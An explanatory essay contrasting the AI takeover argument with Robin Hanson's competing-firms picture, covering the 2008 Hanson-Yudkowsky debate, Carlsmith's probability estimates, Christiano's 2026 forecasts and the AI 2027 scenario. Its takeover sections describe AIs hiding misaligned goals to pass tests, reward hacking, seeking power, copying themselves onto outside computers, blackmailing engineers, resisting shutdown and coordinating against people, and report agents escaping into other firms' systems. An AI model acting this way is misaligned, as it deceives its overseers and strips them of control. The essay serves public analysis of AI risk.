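# AI Takeover or Competing Firms: Two Models of How Advanced AI Develops

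## Two pictures of how advanced AI develops

Forecasters disagree about who will control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some expect AI systems to escape human control and take power. Others expect AI to develop much as most technology has, with many firms selling it and customers, rivals and courts keeping it useful and lawful. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an early version of this question in 2008. The question came up again in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies began to delegate more of their research to their AIs.

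Both stories can start from the same few companies. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had new models out. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put OpenAI's best model level with Anthropic's on one index of ability and three points behind on another. The companies also have stronger systems that they do not sell, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* describes a widening gap between these systems and the ones the public can use.

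In the takeover story, one of these companies turns its research over to its own AIs during 2027. The AIs write the code, run the experiments and design their successors. Each generation does this better than the one before, so a lead of a few months grows until nobody can close it. Along the way, the AIs pick up goals that nobody at the company intended. The company's tests miss this, partly because AIs now help write and grade them. The AIs copy themselves onto computers the company does not run and make themselves indispensable to the officials who might have stopped them, so people are unable to shut them down when they finally try.

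The firm-based story begins the same way, and progress may be just as quick. But engineers change jobs, methods leak, and rivals match each advance within months. A hospital or bank buys AI labour from several suppliers and drops any whose AI pads its bills or gives away its records, and courts make that supplier pay damages. AIs come to do most of the work, including much of the checking of other AIs, while people own the firms and spend the proceeds. An AI that tried to seize power would have to overcome many others of similar ability, whose owners stand to lose if it succeeds. Hanson has long been the best-known defender of this kind of future.

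Both pictures are compatible with highly capable AI and rapid change. The takeover argument has seven premises, and great capability is only one of them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps, including an "extinction" camp that expects people to lose control of superintelligent AI and a "replacement" camp that expects AI to take over human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of states. Some in the replacement camp still foresee radical change, with almost complete automation and people taking part in the economy only as owners and consumers. Most of that camp expects slower progress than the other camps do, so views on speed and control tend to go together, though neither logically implies the other.

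The remaining camp, which Amadori and colleagues call "dominance", fits neither story. Its members agree that the first project to build superintelligence will outrun everyone else, but they think its operators will keep hold of it and so gain military and economic mastery over the world. People would still be in charge, though very few of them. (Two of the four authors work at ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the labels show it a little: the extinction camp includes people who expect humanity to survive in subjection.)

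### The companies, their AIs and the terms of the dispute

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day and sells access to them. A model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting text. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, people or other programs score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

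Training shapes both what a model can do and what it tends to do, but engineers don't write its goals directly. The company chooses what to reward, then examines how the trained model behaves. If a grader only checks whether a program passes its tests, a model can learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call a reward hack. An AI is misaligned when its goals or conduct conflict with what its makers and users intend. The term covers everything from a coding assistant that cheats on a test to a system that has the goal of ruling, and evidence of cheating is not automatically evidence of that goal.

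An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor and shows it the result of each step, and the model chooses the next step until the task is done. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown discussed a group of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Patel estimated that one person working ordinary weeks would need about 4,000 years to think through that much text. Brown explained that a model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so OpenAI splits the thinking among many agents. He said this is somewhat less efficient because no single agent has the whole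 problem in view.

In economics, the word "agent" has an older meaning. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who often knows more about it than the principal does. Car owners delegate to mechanics in this way, and shareholders to chief executives. Because the agent can exploit what the principal cannot see, people have developed remedies such as audits, warranties, bonuses and the threat of taking their business elsewhere. Defenders of the firm-based picture see AIs as a new kind of agent and think adapted versions of these remedies will mostly be enough. Their opponents reply that all of these remedies depend on the principal still being able to dismiss the agent.

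Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Takeover is the abrupt and hostile form, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against the will of the people who built and use them. The slow form is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AIs replace them in the economy, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. Amadori and colleagues list routes to both. An AI might copy itself onto outside hardware or blackmail its engineers. Or organisations might hand it one decision after another because they fear falling behind competitors that have already done so. Competition drives this last route, so people could lose control in the firm-based picture even if no AI stages a coup.

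In the takeover story, AI advances quickly because of a process that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts his argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The version now in dispute is the software intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research repeatedly speed up AI progress without needing more computer chips. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that it is close, explained the mechanism in a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). With the stock of chips fixed and the supply of real-world data roughly fixed, better AIs find ways to get more research out of the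 same chips, which yields better AIs, and the cycle repeats. If it continues through many orders of magnitude before it peters out, about ten years of progress could happen in six months.

The first part of that loop already exists. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently improved about twice as fast as in earlier years, and it attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is unimpressed because Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. Those are fair reasons for caution about the exact figure. A larger problem is that a doubling at one company is consistent with both stories,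 since a loop about to stall would look much the same at this stage as one about to enter runaway growth.

### From a blog debate to the disputes of 2026

Hanson opened the exchange on 12 November 2008 with a business plan from an imaginary company, "UberTool". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to sell almost nothing, keep its improvements secret, and keep using its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the innovation would have to be on the scale of the first animal brains or of human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment,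 since people who really believed in such a plan would not talk that way.

The next day Hanson offered a real case. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team to build them. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if self-improving tools could ever put a small group ahead of everyone else, they would have done so for this team. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do what UberTool could not.

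Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse did not make Engelbart's brain any better at inventing, whereas an AI that improves its own design directly becomes a better designer. He called this recursivity and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wrote that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs should build on their past successes any more than human teams with tools do. The Engelbart case is at most suggestive, because it covers only one team and people did all of the inventing, a condition Yudkowsky expected AI to remove.

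Hanson had written as though a project that dominated all others would be "unfriendly" for that reason. Yudkowsky objected that how powerful a mind is and how it behaves are separate matters, a distinction that still causes trouble, and that one mind could outclass every rival and leave people alone. Much of the 2008 debate was about power, and in particular whether a single project would pull far ahead of the others, which both men called "foom". They argued over the same themes in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. When the book came out in 2013 with a transcript of that meeting, a writer at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson about what would happen if superintelligence came at all. The writer was surprised that Hanson granted even that much, and held that observation teaches more about the world than imagination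 does.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said that more people had backed away from the idea that AI will arrive in a sudden leap, but that he had heard few other reasons for starting work early. He recalled why the leap had mattered so much. If AI arrives all at once, in one place, and nobody can influence it afterwards, all the useful work has to come first. He gave a rough example in which the average expected wait is two centuries. If AI comes in a single advance that could happen in any year, the chance that it comes next year is already half a percent, which he thought was enough to justify starting now. If it comes through a long series of small advances, the wait will be two centuries, give or take 10 percent, and people will see it coming. Hanson thought innovation mostly looks like the second case.

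Hanson had heard one alternative from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. He took Christiano to be saying that ordinary principal-agent problems become disastrous when the agent is very clever, and answered that economists' research on these problems does not show this. Christiano replied that this was not his claim. Whoever was right, the takeover argument had changed. Without a leap, no single AI gets far ahead of the rest, so the danger has to come from many AIs together or from people gradually giving up control. Hanson's best arguments from 2008 were against the leap and do not apply to those versions.

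In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong, but neither his account of how innovation spreads nor the firm-based picture depends on it.

The question returned to a wider public in 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan debated it in Bankless' *AI DEBATE*. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that an intelligence explosion was approaching fast. Narayanan, a Princeton professor, argued that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly. By the autumn of 2026, people inside the industry were also giving warnings. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in saying that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion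 and in urging governments to act. A week later, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) described a Berkeley conference of laboratory executives, officials and campaigners, where people seriously discussed limiting how intelligent a model may be.

Christiano's 2019 argument did not depend on a leap in AI capability, but in November 2026 he said one might be close. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This estimate concerns what such a system could do. Whether it would try depends on its goals, and he thought no single current method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

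Jane Street also returned to the subject. In September it announced a panel for October 2026 in San Francisco, hosted by Ron Minsky, with Kokotajlo, Erdil, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla. No recording or transcript appears to have been released by early December, and it is unclear whether the panel took place. Kokotajlo and Erdil did meet on Patel's podcast, in the conversation published on 27 November. Erdil put the chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that even a 10 to 20% chance calls for a serious plan and that nobody has one.

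Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless the companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be "running the show in a couple years". The two guests also disagreed about how AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and about how much one can infer from today's AIs being generally fairly nice.

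## The argument that AI will escape human control

Kokotajlo's forecast that people will lose control comes at the end of a chain of claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others. The strongest case for expecting a takeover has seven premises:

1. The capability premise: companies will build AIs that outdo humans at the tasks that decide who holds power.
2. The goals premise: those AIs will pursue goals that conflict with what their makers and users want.
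3. The detection premise: the makers will not find and correct those goals in time.
4. The lead premise: the AIs of one project will become far more capable than all others.
5. The coordination premise: AIs from several projects will act together against humans even if none is far ahead.
6. The overthrow premise: AIs that are far ahead or acting together could overcome everyone who resists.
7. The seizure premise: such AIs will expect to gain more by seizing power than by working and trading within the law.

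The argument needs either the lead premise or the coordination premise, and all of the other five premises. Rejecting any one of those five is enough to avoid the conclusion, although people could still lose control of AI gradually, without a takeover.

### Superhuman ability and unintended goals

People who hold the capability premise see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and uses the board game Go as an example. Within about a year, AIs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed to the brain's physical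 limits. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Neurons also fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about two billion times.

Carlsmith's argument requires AIs to outperform the best humans at only some of the tasks that bring power, such as research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They must also make plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. He expected companies to build such AIs because people will want them to do long jobs, such as running a factory or managing a series of experiments.

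The goals premise rests on how companies train these systems, because a reward can measure the wrong thing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers who wanted an AI to finish a boat race rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people trained an AI to grasp an object by rating its attempts, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Such mistakes are generally easy to fix while the AI is weak and people can see what it is doing, but harder once the work is too complicated for raters to judge, because they will then reward whatever looks good to them.

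Even an AI trained with a perfect reward could learn the wrong goal. Suppose engineers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for exits or to look for green arrows, and both goals earn the same reward until somebody moves the arrow. Human evolution is a common comparison. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sex, safety and status, and many now use contraception. Carlsmith thought it was an open empirical question how often AIs would go wrong in this way.

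Paul Christiano thinks current training methods create a risk that AI will escape human control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can. He argued that such agents might come to pursue things that were only correlated with reward in training, and might undermine human control, gather resources and hide what they were doing to get those things. He added that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

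Most of the danger comes from long-term goals, because an AI that cares only about the next few minutes has little time to gather power and use it. Carlsmith considered giving AIs only short-term goals and thought this might well help. But people have long-term projects and will want AIs that can carry them out, and training AIs on long tasks seems likely to make them care about distant results.

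### Why the makers might not notice

Developers can test an AI and retrain it if it wants the wrong things, but an AI that understands its situation has a reason to pass the test even if it does. Its makers will change its goals if it reveals them, but may release it if it hides them, and it can then pursue them later. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training for this reason, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals than it looks. An AI's understanding of what people want doesn't help much. Carlsmith pointed out that a capable AI will probably need that understanding anyway, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about what people want.

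The AI could keep up the pretence long after release. As long as people can catch it and shut it down, it does better to keep working as expected. It might turn against them only when its chances improve, for instance because other misaligned AIs have already thrown society into disorder.

Carlsmith was not sure how common this would be. The AI would have to care enough about the future to want to be released, expect real benefits from release, and fool makers who were probably looking for such deception. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. But the detection premise can come true even if the tests work. A company might see the warning signs and release the AI anyway, because it is very profitable or because a less careful rival is about to release its own.

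### Why power helps with almost any goal

The seizure premise starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. An AI can't pursue its goal after people switch it off or give it a different one, and it will usually get further with more money, computing power and influence. So it has some reason to protect itself and acquire these things whether it wants to cure diseases or collect green arrows.

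Misaligned behavior does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagined an AI that runs the electrical grid for two towns and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. This could do a lot of harm, but the AI is not trying to gain anything by it. The AI would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

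In one small experimental example, OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. As Carlsmith noted, nobody was trying to discourage this behaviour, and the AIs may not have been planning in any rich sense. The experiment shows that training can teach an AI to take control of useful things without anyone asking for it, though this behaviour falls far short of planning to overthrow a government.

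A common objection is that most people are intelligent and have goals, yet do not spend their lives seeking power. Carlsmith answered that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people think it worth devoting their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws, and with moral limits they take seriously. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might gain power easily, and might not share those moral limits.

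The seizure premise is a stronger claim. Power can be useful to an AI even if force isn't the best way to get it, because a capable AI could also earn a great deal by selling its work. Carlsmith allowed that misaligned AIs might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. Whether an AI would resort to force depends on its chance of winning, what it would lose by failing and what it could gain lawfully.

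Carlsmith also listed instrumental convergence among the points where his abstractions were most likely to mislead. Training strongly discourages any power-seeking that the trainers can see, which might give an AI the habit of never considering such plans. He thought this was possible but fragile, because the AI would know enough to see that power would help it and would have to overlook this every time.

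### How AIs could win

Most of the means Carlsmith lists for the overthrow premise are things that criminals and governments already do. AIs could hack into computers, steal or earn money, rent hardware to run more copies of themselves, and pay, deceive or threaten people into working for them. They could also take over automated factories and weapons. In open conflict, they would have some unusual advantages. A biological weapon would not make them ill, they could keep backup copies of themselves, and a government might not know where to strike back.

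He also thought getting power is much harder than seeking it. A modern chip factory costs billions, large projects are difficult to hide, and the world's infrastructure is built around human needs. An AI that outperforms the best individual worker may still not outperform the best organisations, especially if they have loyal AIs of their own. This last point explains why the overthrow premise covers only AIs that are far ahead or acting together. Loyal AIs of similar ability would be humanity's best defence, so the argument depends on humanity's AIs being either hopelessly outclassed or disloyal.

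### One AI far ahead, or many acting together

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the version of the argument in which AI outclasses humans, both in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in *The Problem*, a separate piece written with Bensinger and other MIRI colleagues. *The Problem* argues that AI progress does not stop at human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethal. It also predicts that AI of human-level generality will lead quickly to AI that far surpasses people in economic, scientific and military matters. If so, the first project to get there may be so far ahead that it has no serious competitor when it matters. The piece concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human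 extinction.

MIRI's leaders have been this pessimistic for some time. On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard to (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book was published. It cites Anthropic's discovery in the spring that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and the OpenAI agents that escaped over the summer and broke into other companies' systems. These events support the capability premise and, to some extent, the goals and detection premises. They provide little evidence about the lead premise, because two rival companies had alarming models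 within months of each other.

Christiano described a more gradual route in a 2019 essay and again on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). In this scenario, people hand more and more work to AIs because the AIs do it well. By the time there are 100 billion of these workers, they are collectively much more powerful than humans. It is then too late to change course, because people have no other way of getting the work done and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Christiano said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would by then be AIs that did not want the change reversed.

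No single AI or company has to be ahead for this to happen, but the coordination premise has to be true. If the AIs stayed loyal to different owners, some of them could help people restrain the others. One reason to expect coordination is that a company may run millions of copies of one model, and copies could share information and plan together better than human groups do. Carlsmith could also imagine AIs with quite different goals cooperating against humans. Christiano's account suggests that they might not need an agreement, since each AI could separately prefer not to be replaced and act on that preference. His account also overlaps with gradual disempowerment, since the AIs may never seize anything and people may find that they can't take back the work AIs do.

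### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report was published in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and is now mainly of historical interest. It was an early attempt to put a probability on every step of the argument. He asked how likely AI was, by 2070, to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces what humanity could ever achieve. Each probability below assumes that the claims above it are true.

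| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand power and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
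| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the product to 5% and thought it should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher, because a catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six claims were false. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

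Carlsmith warned readers not to take the numbers as precise. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also knew that long chains of probabilities can mislead, because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the total, and because they struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already come true. The second problem has shrunk since 2021, as events have made the first two claims look close to certain. Setting both to 100% and changing nothing else raises his estimate to almost 10%, so AI progress alone could nearly double the original figure, even without new evidence that AIs have dangerous goals.

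Carlsmith's six claims only roughly match the seven premises. His first two cover the capability premise, and the next two mix the goals, detection and seizure premises. His fifth, to which he gave a probability of only 40%, combines the overthrow premise with the question of whether one AI is far ahead or many act together. He deliberately put less weight than earlier writers on sudden leaps and on one project dominating the world, and he thought AIs could gain power by much the same means with or without them.

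### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he gave his forecasts as a private citizen. When he joined the board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. On Patel's podcast in November, he said the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers developed AI as fast as they could.

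Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that the board member had changed his mind because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. Both developments are reasons to expect powerful AI sooner, but neither is new evidence about what goals it would have.

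EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover over three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. The September figure of 15% allowed for the chance that companies would act, so the two figures don't show that his estimate rose. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year carries a condition similar to that of the 50% figure. Most of the gap between the one-in-three figure and the 10% comes from the other premises, such as whether the AIs would want power and whether people would catch them in time, and from the chance that a takeover would come after the year ended.

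Christiano's scenario starts with a company that has automated its AI research. In September he thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years, and he cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be possible within 18 months. A software intelligence explosion could follow, in which algorithms improve more in six months than they have in the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. Christiano believes the result would be superintelligence, but he thinks the evidence on whether research would speed up in this way is very uncertain.

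Meanwhile some of the AIs acquire goals that conflict with the company's, and at some point people can no longer control them. Christiano doubts that the companies assess risk and govern themselves well enough to notice when things start to go wrong, or to respond if they do.

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarised what could follow. A large group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the US government. Häggström thought all of this might plausibly happen within six to twelve months, but noted that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

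This scenario relies more on the lead premise than Christiano's 2021 account did, because the threat comes from one company's AIs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, found little new in it apart from the dates, and thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

Christiano also worries that if a company became alarmed and stopped, a foreign government that had stolen its models or methods could carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed this, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share this view. Theft also complicates the lead premise,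 because it would make a dangerous project harder to stop but would also help rivals catch up with it.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a similar story in much more detail in *AI 2027*, basing the plot partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2027 it automates most of its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. This leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that is misaligned but appears to comply, while an arms race discourages anyone from stopping.

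The story has two endings. In "slowdown", OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In "race", OpenBrain keeps going and the AIs take over. Interviewers at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, summarised the scenario as human-level AI by 2027 and a takeover by 2030.

The title *AI 2027* misled some people about what its writers expected. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, had ranged from 2028 to 2035. Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had tried to make the story as plausible as possible for one with that much detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but would have given people less to argue with.

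They have since revised their forecasts several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's figures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they thought it was nearer 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Their August forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), were slightly earlier again.

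METR's report on Anthropic then caused a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

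So most of the scenario's figures for 2025 assumed faster progress than occurred, but on this estimate it understated how much AI would speed up AI research. The speedup matters more for the lead premise, though the estimate depends heavily on METR's report about one company. All of these revisions concern dates and speed, and they leave open whether an AI as capable as Agent-4 would also be misaligned.

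The AI Futures Project has also reconsidered OpenBrain's lead. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* opens by noting that several companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026. It gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and explores what happens if Agent-4 resists being shut down. Because the gap is so small, a takeover depends much more on whether the rivals' AIs would join Agent-4 or help people stop it.

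## The argument that AI will develop through competing firms

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the outcome depends heavily on rivals who are only a month behind. Hanson bases his version of the competing-firms model on the expectation that leading AIs will normally have close rivals. Other writers reach similar views for different reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. The engineer Eric Drexler expected many limited systems instead of one general agent. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett think most of AI's effects will come from automating ordinary work. These writers disagree about how fast the world will change and whether people will still be running it afterwards.

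### Hanson's "lawful capitalism"

Hanson set out his scenario in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette in 2023. Thousands of people had just signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson responded as an economist, treating AIs as workers or as machines depending on the question. He thought economics would apply to AIs even if their minds were strange, because most economic theory already describes imaginary agents who always make the best possible move. This addresses the worry that AIs will be too clever for the theory. But much of the theory also assumes that contracts and property rights can be enforced, and a large part of the dispute is about whether people could still enforce them.

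Hanson's scenario starts from the view that most innovation, in biology and in human history, has come in small steps, even in fast periods such as the Industrial Revolution. Progress can be fast without being "lumpy", his word for progress that depends on a few breakthroughs that change everything at once. He adds that most change for at least the past century has been peaceful and lawful.

If AI advances through many small steps, no organisation is likely to get far ahead. Hanson therefore expects many organisations to supply many AIs, and the best AI in each field to have many rivals of similar ability. He also points out that the suppliers are already "superintelligent" in one sense, since a large company or government agency can do mental work far beyond any individual's ability. A very capable AI would face such organisations from the start.

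Hanson responds to the fear of misaligned AI by arguing that companies roughly control how their AIs behave, and customers choose among the companies. Everyday use shows what an AI tends to do, and its makers can also test it in unusual situations. He accepts that an AI might behave well in ordinary conditions and deceive people when it can get away with it. But a human employee might do the same, and employers respond by testing for deception and watching more closely when circumstances change. He also accepts that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, though he considers this rare.

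When an AI goes wrong, its maker and its customers mostly suffer the harm, so both have good reason to monitor it. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to carry insurance. An incident in the summer of 2026 weakens this part of the argument somewhat. OpenAI agents escaped and broke into other companies' systems, so some of the harm fell on outsiders. One incident can't show how common such cases will be, but it is the kind of case for which Hanson wanted stronger liability law.

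Hanson thinks even the worst failures would resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from the owners of their firm. Such events harm the country or firm concerned but usually not the rest of the world. However, if many governments and industries ran on one company's AIs, a coup by those AIs would affect far more than the company. Hanson's view that the harm would be limited therefore depends on his expectation that there will be many able rivals.

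He relies on rivalry again when he discusses propaganda. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individual minds for decades, he says, and people cope by listening to competing persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. He thinks people can do the same when the persuaders are AIs.

### What Hanson concedes

Hanson does not promise that people will like this future. An AI-dominated economy might grow so fast that people alive today would see changes that would otherwise take thousands of years. He describes progress in his main scenario as gradual but rapid. He declines to guess when AIs might turn from powerful tools into conscious agents, because he thinks the timing makes little difference to his analysis.

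Hanson also expects AIs, their owners, and the owners of what AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land, to grow richer relative to everyone else, a group that includes almost everyone today. If the change came suddenly, these people would lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He doesn't consider this the most likely course, but he thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

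He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. He prefers this to having each government tax local AI to fund a basic income, because the new economy might be concentrated in a few parts of the world. People or their benefactors would have to buy the policies before the jobs disappeared, and courts would have to be able to make the insurers pay afterwards.

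AIs might also grow rich without any sudden break, by being more patient than people, more productive, or better protected from theft. They could collect agency rents when they do work that their owners can't easily follow, although Hanson finds no support in economics for the idea that these rents grow with the agent's intelligence. People might then live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilisation. Hanson knows that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earn their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things.

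This brings Hanson surprisingly close to Christiano's scenario in which 100 billion AI workers do almost everything. Hanson stresses that people could still own a great deal, while Christiano stresses that they could no longer reverse the change. Both could be right, because people could keep everything they own and live comfortably but still lose control if they can no longer correct the AIs they depend on.

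Hanson does not rule out violence either. In a mild revolt, AIs would free themselves and leave other property alone. He thinks this would cost humans little, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would hold their wages near the cost of running them. He therefore advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. In what he calls a "grabby" revolt, a coalition of AIs and their allies would seize everything else too, and most humans might die. He replies that any coalition that thinks itself strong enough could attempt this today. For example, working adults could kill retirees and take their savings. He thinks law and the fear of becoming the next target prevent this more than kindness does.

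He also expects that people will eventually be able to run copies of human brains on computers. He finds this consoling because he regards these emulations as far more human than other AIs, and thinks they may long remain cheaper for many important tasks. But other AIs have arrived first and are already doing AI research and mathematics.

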